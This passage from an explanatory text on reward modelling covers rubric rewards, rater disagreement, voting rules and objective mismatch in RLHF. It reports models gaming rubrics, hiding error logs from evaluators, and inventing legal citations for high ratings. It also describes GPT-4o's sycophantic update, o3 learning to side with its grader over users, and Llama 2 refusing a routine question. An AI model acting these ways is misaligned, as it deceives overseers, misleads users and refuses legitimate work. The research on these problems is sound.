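Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that it applies and 0 if not. Faults have negative weights, and a response that avoids a fault earns the absolute value of its weight. Suppose a rubric for the landlord assigns weights of 3 to stating the amount owed, 2 to citing the legal deadline, 1 to courtesy and −3 to an insult. A earns 9/9. B states the amount and the deadline but contains an insult, so it earns 5/9, or 0.56. C is courteous and contains no insult, so it earns 4/9, or 0.44. If the weight of an insult is −5 instead, B earns 5/11 and C earns 6/11, so C scores higher even though it states neither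 the amount nor the deadline.

The source of the weights varies. In *MatrixReward* (2026), a language model writes three to five criteria for each prompt and rates the importance of each from 1 to 3. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a paper on open-ended writing, an AI judge comments on every item and scores it out of a maximum, and a program combines the scores into the reward.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, estimate the weights from rankings. They had a language model turn Anthropic's constitution, a document about how its Claude models should behave, into 329 criteria. They used 89 of these and fitted weights so that the weighted sum predicted how an AI model ranked responses. For the model Gemma, the fitted reward was higher for responses that flattered the user, although the constitution discourages flattery. Because flattery had its own weight, the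 researchers could see the problem and reverse it, and the trained models then depended less on the user's opinion. Raising one weight also made models more helpful, but more harmful too. Gaebler and colleagues say that their method does not determine which priorities are right.

A weighted sum may also be the wrong way to combine scores for creative work. *QUIET* (2026) argues that the quality of creative writing depends on how its dimensions interact, which separate scores miss. A blunt sentence can improve one story and weaken another, so no fixed weight for bluntness suits both.

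### Whether models game rubrics

The strongest evidence comes from long answers to medical and scientific questions. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on rubric rewards and had three stronger AI models from different companies check the same criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward rose much faster than the stronger judges' scores. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a more accurate training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of all cases where the training judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion required several things and the response met only some of them.

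Using a more accurate judge in training solved only part of the problem. The three strong judges also compared the medical model trained this way to the original model. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but when they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, since it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong.

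This is good evidence that rubric scores exaggerate improvement, but weaker evidence that the answers became worse, because the judges without a rubric were also AI models and may have penalized long answers just for being long. The researchers ran each training condition only once. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the same model's score kept improving until the end of training, but that test also uses rubrics.

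Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found that training on rubrics first helps and then harms. They trained Qwen3-8B on science questions and had a stronger judge score it on a different set. Its score peaked at 67.5% and then fell by 21.5 points, although the rewards in training stayed high. They then tried leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single trick would always raise the reward. Leaving out about half raised the average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, but the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Stopping at the peak would have worked better than training to the end with either full or partial rubrics. But finding the peak requires a reliable judge, and the stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the one used in training.

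*RARE* (2026) instead replaces criteria during training once they no longer separate good responses from bad. If every letter states the amount owed, for example, that criterion no longer affects training. New criteria can separate the responses again, but they also change the objective while the model is learning it.

For creative writing, there is more evidence about the judges than about the effects of training. In *R2-Write* (2026), three experts reviewed AI judges' rubric scores for 50 creative texts and agreed with 89.3% of the scores. The experts saw each judge's score and reasoning first, which may have encouraged them to agree. The texts also came from a training dataset, not from a model that had learned to exploit the rubric, and Yang and colleagues found that such exploitation begins late in training.

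### Feedback in words

A written comment can explain what is wrong and why, but training still needs numbers. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) converts written critiques into a number for each token. GPT-4o writes a critique of each response and lists its good and poor passages, and a reward model learns to produce the same kind of critique and lists. A program then gives every token in a good passage +1, every token in a poor passage −1 and every other token 0. Reinforcement learning uses these numbers together with a KL penalty.

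In the paper's experiments, this method trained better models than ordinary single rewards did for summaries, code and answers to questions. The gain shows that locating errors is useful, but the scores lose much of the critique's meaning. The program gives a serious mistake and a clumsy phrase the same −1 per token, and a long good passage gets a larger total reward than a short one. Omissions are especially hard to score, because a missing fact has no tokens to mark. In one of the paper's examples, the critique's complaint is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection, but the list of poor passages contains "first time author" and "finding a good editor". The reward model also missed many faults, and on general questions it found only 22% of the tokens marked as poor in the reference data.

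In this method, GPT-4o chooses the passages, and the researchers fixed the values +1 and −1. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives more of that control to the person whose preferences the model is learning. The system infers from a choice what the person cares about, such as privacy or emotional depth, and states it in words. The person can confirm, remove or change each statement, and the system turns the corrections back into weights in a weighted sum. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, these corrections improved predictions of later choices.

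Neither experiment involved judging a language model's responses, which are harder to describe using a set of named qualities. When the researchers applied the method to such responses, 15 qualities captured only about 6% of the variation between them, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines.

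## Reducing many raters to one number

Even a developer who knew exactly how each rater weighs usefulness against toxicity would still have to combine five verdicts on the insulting letter (B) into one reward. Three raters call it toxic and two do not. How the developer should combine these votes depends partly on why they differ, because a careless vote deserves less weight than a considered one.

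### Three reasons for a 60–40 split

Raters may disagree because some are careless, because the text or the instructions are ambiguous, or because they have different values or experiences. Suppose a large group judges B and 60% of the answers are "toxic". Perhaps everyone would call B toxic after reading it carefully, and the other 40% of answers are slips. Perhaps the instructions don't say whether insulting a dishonest landlord counts as toxic, so each person hesitates and says yes 60% of the time. Or perhaps 60% of people firmly believe such a letter is toxic and 40% firmly believe it isn't.

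These three groups produce the same labels, but they behave differently when the same people judge the letter again a few weeks later.

| Cause of the split | Two different raters agree | A rater repeats their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | 52% | 52% |
| Ambiguity | 52% | 52% |
| Firm differences | 52% | 100% |

If a rater gives one answer with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, two independent answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so repeating the question reveals which differences between raters are firm. Distinguishing slips from ambiguity also requires the raters' answers about other texts, because a careless rater is inconsistent even about obvious insults, while an ambiguous letter makes even careful raters inconsistent.

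Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turn this reasoning into a statistical model. They write the error in a label as

$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

where $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of text $j$, $\rho_i$ is the stable tendency of rater $i$, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is whatever varies from one occasion $t$ to the next, such as tiredness. In their illustration, two people check the same claims twice. One marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as true both times and the other marks it as false both times, which points to a stable difference such as medical knowledge. A person who first accepts and then rejects the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth has probably just slipped. This version of the model counts consistent dissent as error, because it assumes one true label per text. Chew and colleagues also give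 a version where the true label can differ from person to person, which suits toxicity better than it suits vitamin D.

In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), sixteen people labelled 200 texts for four tasks and labelled them again two weeks later. When judging whether posts were offensive, they disagreed with each other 32% of the time and with their own earlier labels 26% of the time, so inconsistency within each person could account for about four-fifths of the disagreement between people. That share is probably unusually high, because the researchers deliberately picked texts that earlier raters had disagreed about. Still, the result suggests that not every split vote reflects a conflict of values.

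The experiment did not confirm that repeated ratings can separate ambiguity from differences of opinion. Two experts classified the texts as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward, and their classifications did not predict how consistent the raters had been. The test was weak, however, because the experts agreed poorly with each other. Consistent ratings also do not rule out ambiguity, since two people can read "It would be a shame if something happened to your car" differently and each stick to their reading for years. They would appear to have different values, although a clearer sentence would bring them into agreement.

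Asking raters for reasons helps with such cases. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), raters judged how one sentence relates to another, explained their labels, and later checked their own explanations and each other's. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after raters withdrew labels they no longer accepted, and to 0.69 after the checks by others. The initial disagreements included many errors as well as legitimate differences. The last figure needs some caution because others' checks can also remove unusual but valid readings.

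Raters' answering habits can also look like disagreement. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes a rater who named a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 texts and rarely added a second. Low agreement with the other raters may then reflect reluctance to fill in the form more than a different view of the emotions.

### Who disagrees about toxicity

For *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives*, Deepak Kumar and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people in the United States to study how people differ in judging toxicity. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", then answered questions about their background and experiences. The researchers counted ratings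 of "moderately toxic" and above as toxic, and estimated the effect of each trait while holding the others constant.

For each trait, the table shows the change in the odds that a person calls a random comment toxic. To make the odds easier to read, the last column uses an example in which an otherwise identical person without the trait calls 30% of comments toxic.

| Trait | Odds multiplied by | 30% becomes |
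|---|---|---|
| Religion very important (compared with not important) | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Has seen others targeted | 0.78 | 25% |

Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or between conservatives and liberals. Being a target of harassment and witnessing it had opposite effects. Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets empathise with other victims, while witnesses compare each comment with worse ones they have seen. The survey cannot test these explanations. Raters also answered the harassment questions only after the rating task, so the comments may have influenced what they remembered or counted as harassment.

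The raters disagreed about reasons as well as verdicts. All the raters chose the same categories, such as insult or threat, for only 0.4% of the comments that they all rated as toxic to some degree. The researchers had deliberately included many borderline comments, so disagreement in ordinary online discussion would be lower. Still, a developer whose raters have mostly never been targets of abuse will get a different average from one who hires many raters who have, even if both groups follow the same instructions and work equally carefully.

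### Disagreement about chatbots

Most datasets have only a few raters per text, which makes it hard to measure how opinion is split. If three of five raters vote yes, the true share of people who would vote yes could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Because everyone judged every conversation, no group could seem stricter just because it had received worse conversations.

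The researchers removed 19 raters who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. That left 104 votes per conversation.

Aroyo and colleagues balanced recruitment across age groups and ethnicities, and compared agreement within each ethnic group. Which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters had the highest agreement on a standard measure of reliability, while White raters were the most likely to settle on one popular answer. The groups had only 13 to 25 members after the removals, so these results are weak evidence about the populations the raters came from.

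*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports a much larger study, in which 23,404 people in Britain and the United States each talked to two anonymous chatbots at once and chose the better one. The study ranked 28 models. On average, a model's rank moved by 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth.

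Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so some of this movement is due to chance. But every group contributed a similar number of comparisons, so chance alone should not make age matter twice as much as politics. The result also differs from the toxicity survey, where age had a smaller effect than religion or sexual orientation. How much each trait matters seems to depend on what people are judging.

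Searching for demographic patterns in people's values can easily produce false positives. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) looked for such patterns in 13 values using PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots and their stated preferences. It presents the results only as hypotheses for later studies.

### Different rules for the same five raters

After removing careless votes and clarifying the instructions, a developer still needs a rule for combining the remaining conflicting votes into one number. The table shows the results of several such rules for the three letters.

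| Rule | A: firm and polite | B: insulting | C: useless | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 | A, B, C |
| Median score | 4 | 2 | 2 | A, then a tie |
| Comparisons won, out of 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 | A, B, C |
| Opponents beaten by a majority | 2 | 0 | 1 | A, C, B |
| Average of Raters 1 and 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.5 | B, A, C |
| Average of Raters 3 to 5 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 | A, C, B |

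Three of the five raters prefer the useless letter C to the insulting letter B, but B has the higher average because raters 1 and 2 scored it 3 and 4 points above C, while the other three scored C only 1 point above B. The higher average is a good reason to favour B only if a point means the same to all five raters.

The last two rows are separate rewards for two groups, and either group may disagree with the average. A developer can also choose a *jury*, a panel whose members represent the people whose judgement should count. Who sits on the jury can decide which letter wins. If the jury consists of Raters 1, 2 and 3, the insulting letter beats each of the other two by 2 votes to 1. A developer might reasonably want tenants, landlords or housing lawyers on the jury, but the ratings cannot show who belongs there.

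*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), describes a rule that rewards broad approval by multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them. A response worth 2 to everyone then beats one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half, although the averages are equal. The rule also ranks the dull letter that all five raters scored at 3 above B. Both average 3.0, but the dull letter's product is 243 and B's is 100. However, multiplying scores requires a scale with a meaningful zero. If the scale ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, Rater 5's score, the lowest possible, would make B's product zero whatever the other four raters thought.

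### The hidden voting rule

The Bradley–Terry fit also ranked B above C, but its data did not include the size of anyone's preference. B ranked higher because two raters preferred it even to A, while nobody preferred C to A.

In general, when raters compare every pair equally often and each response can have its own reward, the fit ranks responses by their total number of wins. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. As in the earlier fit, predicted wins equal actual wins, $W_i$. Dividing by the five raters and adding half a win for an imaginary comparison of each response with itself gives

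$$\frac{W_i}{5} + \frac{1}{2} = f(r_i), \qquad \text{where } f(t) = \sum_j \sigma(t - r_j)$$

The sum runs over all the responses. The function $f$ is the same for each of them and always rises with $t$, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward.

Ranking by total wins is an old voting rule called the *Borda count*, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. With three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. If the five raters are the voters, A gets 8 points, B 4 and C 3, the same as their numbers of wins.

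*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement in RLHF but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on applying to college. Most of the company's customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of the students are well off and each lose 1 point of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant therefore raises average utility by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points, but students prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

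Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the fit normally ranks responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average follow the same random pattern for every response. This is plausible for slips and moods, but not for the Pell Grant example, where opinions about one answer differ by income. They prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons, however many it has. The proof about Ana and Ben needed two prompts to reach a similar conclusion, but with several people one prompt is enough, because the vote of a student who gains 20 points counts the same as the vote of one who loses 1.

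The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If Raters 3 and 4 falsely claim to prefer the useless letter C to A, the totals become 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B. Their favourite still wins, and the letter they dislike most drops to last. Hired raters have little reason to do this, and they rarely know what else is in the dataset. The risk is greater when a chatbot learns from its users, some of whom may want to change its behaviour.

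Two ordinary decisions about the data can reverse the order of B and C without any change in raters' opinions. Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority verdict before training, which treats the minority as noise. The reward model then ranks responses by how many others they beat, which puts C above B. Including similar responses can also reverse the order. Suppose the dataset also includes three near-copies of C, and raters split evenly between the copies but otherwise treat them like C. Then C has 10.5 wins and B has 10. Halpern and colleagues consider this a realistic problem because language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours, but it requires a definition of "close".

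### What Arrow's theorem shows

Some trouble of this kind is unavoidable. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that take each person's ranking of three or more options and return a single ranking for the group. It considers four conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everybody ranks X above Y, the group does too.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how people order X and Y, and not on any third option.
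- No single person's strict preferences always decide the result.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. The Borda count violates the third. If the dataset contained only comparisons between B and C, C would win by 3 to 2, but including A puts B ahead. Deciding each pair by majority meets the third condition but may not produce a ranking. If one rater ranks three letters A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each rater is consistent, but no reward can match the group's preferences.

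A reward model can even violate the second condition. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that the model that best fits most comparisons may rank two responses in the opposite order from every rater, because it scores all responses with the same parameters.

Majority preferences can still form a consistent order in some groups under Arrow's theorem. The majorities among the five raters, for example, give the order A, C, B. The theorem also assumes that the input consists of rankings, so it does not apply directly to scores. Averaging scores treats everyone equally, respects unanimity, and compares B with C using only the scores for B and C. It avoids Arrow's conclusion because scores contain information that rankings leave out.

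This way around the impossibility works only if a given score means the same thing from every rater. Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility returns when utilities are cardinal but not comparable between people. Standardising each rater's scores doesn't solve the problem, because the adjusted gap between B and C then depends on how the rater scored A, which violates the third condition again. The developer still has to judge how much each rater's points should count, which was also the difficulty with willingness to pay.

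Finally, the theorem is about finding one ranking for everybody. Elections need one because a country has one president, but a language model can write different letters for different people.

### Proposals for handling disagreement

Researchers have proposed keeping more of the disagreement in the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues train one that predicts a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each response. The predicted chance that a rater prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is

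$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped function. If the means differ by 1, the chance is 92% when both spreads are 0.5 but only 64% when both are 2.

They tested this idea on data from Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The reward model was given no information about which instruction a rater had followed. It could explain 0.53 of the variation from the text alone, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 for models trained on only one kind of judgement, so the method detected the conflict. A related version, which predicts a probability for each of several possible rewards, helped with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of them. Using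 the lowest 1% of the predicted rewards, instead of the average, cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

This result supports the method for conflicting instructions, but does not show how well the method handles people with different values. The researchers also scored ready-made answers rather than training a chatbot. Judging a response by its lowest predicted rewards nearly gives a small group of critics a veto. That is sensible when the response explains how to make a weapon, but not when it is a frank letter that a few readers would find rude.

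*Nash learning from human feedback* instead uses the comparisons directly, without a reward. It trains a policy whose responses raters prefer at least half the time to those of any rival policy. With the three raters whose majority preferences form a cycle, the policy would write each letter a third of the time. With the five landlord raters, it would always write A. Halpern and colleagues report that, when raters choose very decisively, this method's worst-case loss of average utility is at most about half of what Bradley–Terry rewards can lose. No rule can do better with one anonymous comparison per rater. This guarantee covers only the worst case, so the usual difference may be much smaller.

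Collecting more than one comparison from each person would also help. With only one, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one in which half the people strongly prefer the first response and half strongly prefer the second. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart, under some assumptions about how preferences vary. Developers would need to record which judgements came from the same person, which is easy if they plan for it.

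*Pluralist* proposals use several rewards. A developer can group raters by background or by the pattern of their choices, train one reward model per group, and let users pick the model that suits them. Alternatively, the chatbot can present several answers that reflect different views. The toxicity survey suggests that background is a poor substitute for individual opinion. Adjusting the cutoff of Perspective API's toxicity score for each person improved accuracy by 86% on average, compared with 22% when adjusting it for each demographic group. Few users provide enough judgements to train a reward model from scratch, so methods for individuals usually learn a set of components from everyone's judgements and then estimate how much weight each user gives to each component.

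The main objection to a personal reward is that it can teach a model to flatter the user. A tenant who marks down every letter that admits a weakness in their case will soon get letters that overstate the case, and may lose in court. Halpern and colleagues note that personal rewards may reinforce people's existing views and narrow the information they see, and that some researchers want to limit such rewards. The editable preference statements that Wojtowicz and colleagues developed could help, because a user who sees "likes to be agreed with" in writing might delete it, though many users would leave it in or never read the statements.

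A developer may also train the model on its own policy instead of following the raters. One reason is that ratings leave out other people affected, such as the landlord who receives the letter. Another is that the developer is answerable for what the model writes, and a threat can be unacceptable even if most raters enjoyed it. On this view, raters should apply a written standard, and disagreement about what it requires is a reason to improve the wording or the training. Halpern and colleagues reply that a written constitution only moves the problem to the principles, because somebody still has to choose them and decide what happens when they conflict.

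A user's preference for short or formal letters affects hardly anyone else, so there is little reason to average it with the preferences of strangers. But the case for a shared reward is stronger for rules that protect people outside the conversation, such as a rule against threats, because a personal reward would let the user switch that protection off.

### How well reward models follow different preferences

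A reward model can serve different people only if its scores reflect what each of them wants. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested the simplest case, where the user states a preference in the prompt. Language models wrote four responses to each of 1,097 requests, varying features such as formality, length and technical detail. Models then wrote a prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, the user asks for a precise legal definition in one prompt and an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop in another. The reward model should give the highest reward to the response that fits the prompt.

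| | Best of 24 reward models | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the better of two responses | 70.0% | 50% |
| Picks the right response out of four | 49.3% | 25% |

Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, did best on pairs and nearly matched the best result on sets of four. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general language model that ranked all four responses at once, did best on sets of four, but its judgements were unstable. When Zhou and Li reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, it gave the same ranking for all three wordings only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for Skywork.

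The prompt states the preference, so a single reward $r(x, y)$ could in principle get every case right, and averaging over people did not cause these errors. Inferring preferences that users have not stated should be even harder. However, the test covers only style, in English, and language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. All 24 reward models were built on open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

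## What this means for stating the objective

Raters can be wrong about what they are reading, so training could produce bad letters even if a developer solved every problem described so far. This is true even if the reward model predicts each rater's score exactly and everyone agrees on how to combine the scores.

### Ratings as the goal or as evidence

Suppose the model writes a new letter for the tenant and cites a court ruling it invented, which orders landlords to return deposits within ten days. The five raters don't check the citation, and all of them give the letter a 5. The landlord's lawyer then finds that the ruling doesn't exist, and the tenant loses all credibility. If the raters had known the ruling was invented, they would have given the letter a 1.

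If a high rating is the goal, 5 is the correct reward and training should make such letters common. The developer has no reason to tell the raters about the ruling, because that would lower the score. If a rating is imperfect evidence of something the raters care about, such as an honest letter that works, then 5 is an error. The developer should then get the ruling checked, change the reward to 1, and be more cautious about high scores for other letters with citations.

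A high rating can also become weaker evidence during training. Suppose raters give a 5 to 60% of letters that cite a real ruling and to 90% of letters that cite an invented one, because the model can tailor an invented ruling to the tenant's case. If 5% of all letters cite an invented ruling, about 93% of those that score 5 cite a real one. If training raises the invented share to 50%, only 40% of the letters that score 5 cite a real ruling, even though the raters judge letters the same way as before.

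For some requests, getting a good rating is nearly the same as meeting the goal. If someone asks for a joke and laughs at it, hardly anything they learn later could show that it wasn't funny. The two differ when a response has consequences or makes claims that the rater cannot see or check.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a simple case of this kind. An AI agent installs software, and the human evaluator sees only a log of the output. If the agent can hide error messages from the log, training on the evaluator's choices can favour hiding the messages over avoiding the errors. The paper calls this *deceptive inflation*, because the evaluator systematically overestimates how well the agent did.

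### The argument against maximising ratings

These cases support a general argument that the average rating is the wrong objective:

1. Raters care about something other than the ratings they give, such as whether the tenant gets the deposit back.
2. A rating depends on what the rater sees and believes about a response.
3. Some responses earn a higher rating by giving the rater a false or incomplete picture.
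4. Training that maximises the average rating makes such a response more likely whenever it earns more than the honest alternatives.
5. Maximising ratings can therefore lead a model to write responses that the raters themselves would reject if they knew the facts.

The first two premises are hard to deny. The third depends on the task, since it is hard to fool a rater about the sum of two small numbers. The fourth follows from the training objective, but training can only reinforce responses that the model sometimes writes, and the KL penalty limits how common initially rare responses can become. The argument therefore shows the direction of training's effect, but not its size.

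One reply is that better-informed raters would close the gap, because the third premise fails if raters know everything relevant. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes *foresight value*, the benefit a person expects from a response when they read it, from *hindsight value*, which takes into account what happens afterwards. Ordinary ratings measure foresight value, which the model can influence by what it tells the person. *RLHS* instead uses an AI model to simulate the consequences before anyone gives feedback, and shows theoretically that giving raters hindsight generally reduces misalignment.

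This reply is good practical advice, and it would probably work in the landlord example, because a rater who saw the lawyer's answer would not give the letter a 5. But the simulation must be right about the world. A simulated lawyer who also believed in the ruling would only confirm the mistake. The reply also depends on ratings being evidence, because if they were the goal, there would be no errors in them for better-informed raters to correct.

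Giving the evaluator more information also has a drawback. In another example from *When Your AIs Deceive You*, the agent can produce a detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read. Training may favour the detailed log anyway, because without it the evaluator would underestimate the agent's work. A model could similarly learn to fill the tenant's letter with proof that it had been careful.

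### Objective mismatch

Developers also measure success differently at each stage of RLHF. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) uses the term *objective mismatch* for the mistaken assumption that these measures rise and fall together.

| Stage | Usual measure of success |
|---|---|
| Training the reward model | how often it ranks new pairs of responses as the raters did |
| Training the policy | the average reward of the policy's own responses |
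| Final evaluation | test results, or how often judges prefer the model to another |

Reward models usually reach an accuracy of only 60–75% on the first measure. Raters often disagree with each other, so no model could match them all, and these figures may be better than they sound. Lambert and Calandra therefore want researchers to find out the highest accuracy a model could reach. But even a high accuracy is measured on responses from an existing dataset, and the policy soon writes responses that are not in it.

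A model's reward can rise without the model improving, but developers commonly assume that the two go together and use extra computing power to look for training runs where the reward rises steadily. Llama 2's chat model illustrates the risk. It refused to answer "How do I kill a Linux process", a routine question about stopping a program, as if it were about killing a living creature. Lambert and Calandra attribute such behaviour to reward models that overvalue certain phrases, such as safety warnings, so that training pushes the chat model towards them.

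DPO removes one source of mismatch by combining the reward model and the policy, but it still depends on which comparisons and final tests are chosen. Lambert and Calandra suggest that the underlying cause may be the lack of a formal objective for human preferences. Their paper collects known failures and doesn't quantify how closely the three measures agree, so it is better evidence that mismatch exists than of how large it is.

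### When reward rises and quality falls

*Overoptimisation* occurs when further training still raises the reward but makes the responses worse. The formula for the ideal policy shows how this can happen. Suppose the model can write three letters:

- a useless letter, with a reward of 2 and a true worth of 2
- a good letter, with a reward of 4 and a true worth of 4
- the letter with the invented ruling, with a reward of 5 and a true worth of 1

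The reference model writes the three texts 70%, 29% and 1% of the time. Lowering $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty, lets training change the model more.

| $\beta$ | Share with the invented ruling | Average reward | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 7% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 11% | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.25 | 65% | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 |

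At first, training mostly replaces useless letters with good ones, so the average reward and the average true worth both rise. Once few useless letters are left, the average reward can keep rising only if letters with the invented ruling replace good ones. A developer who sees only the rewards cannot tell when the true worth peaked.

The rubric experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Mahmoud and colleagues fit this pattern. In Yang and colleagues' study, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak while the training rewards stayed high. AI models judged the quality in both studies, so the size of the decline that human judges would see is uncertain.

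Overoptimisation is predictable to some extent. Lambert and Calandra cite 2022 work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that found regular patterns in it, both with PPO and with the simpler method of generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. Training several reward models and combining their scores reduces the problem, because when one model overrates a response, the others may not. Combining scores doesn't help with the invented ruling if all the models were trained on judgements from raters who never looked it up.

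### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

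OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI considers that signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

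The tests before release did not stop the update, for several reasons:

- OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour gave good results, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy.
- OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as the new reward signal, so it was poorly suited to revealing that the feedback was misleading.
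- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode fits the second reading of a rating. A thumbs-up is good evidence that a user liked an answer and weaker evidence that the answer helped. OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account of the same events, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would bring the measure closer to hindsight, though a user can stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

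The evidence about the cause is limited. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and added newer data. OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal. The evidence about the tests is stronger, because OpenAI already had the favourable results when it released a model that it soon withdrew.

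### Whether a model learns to side with its grader

A model that pleases users because it was rewarded for doing so may have learned either to be agreeable or to work out what earns a reward and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call the second tendency *reward-seeking*. They define it by how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, where a grader is whatever scores its responses.

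Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave identically as long as both want the same thing. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created a conflict. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks in which the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. They then measured

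$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is how often the model uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the opposite. The second is how often it uses $f$ when the preferences are swapped. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over $D$'s. The two preferences must conflict because a model that learned only the grader's taste might assume that users share it.

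They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership more than earlier versions did. The gap between parties other than the grader changed much less, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to anything in the invented documents.

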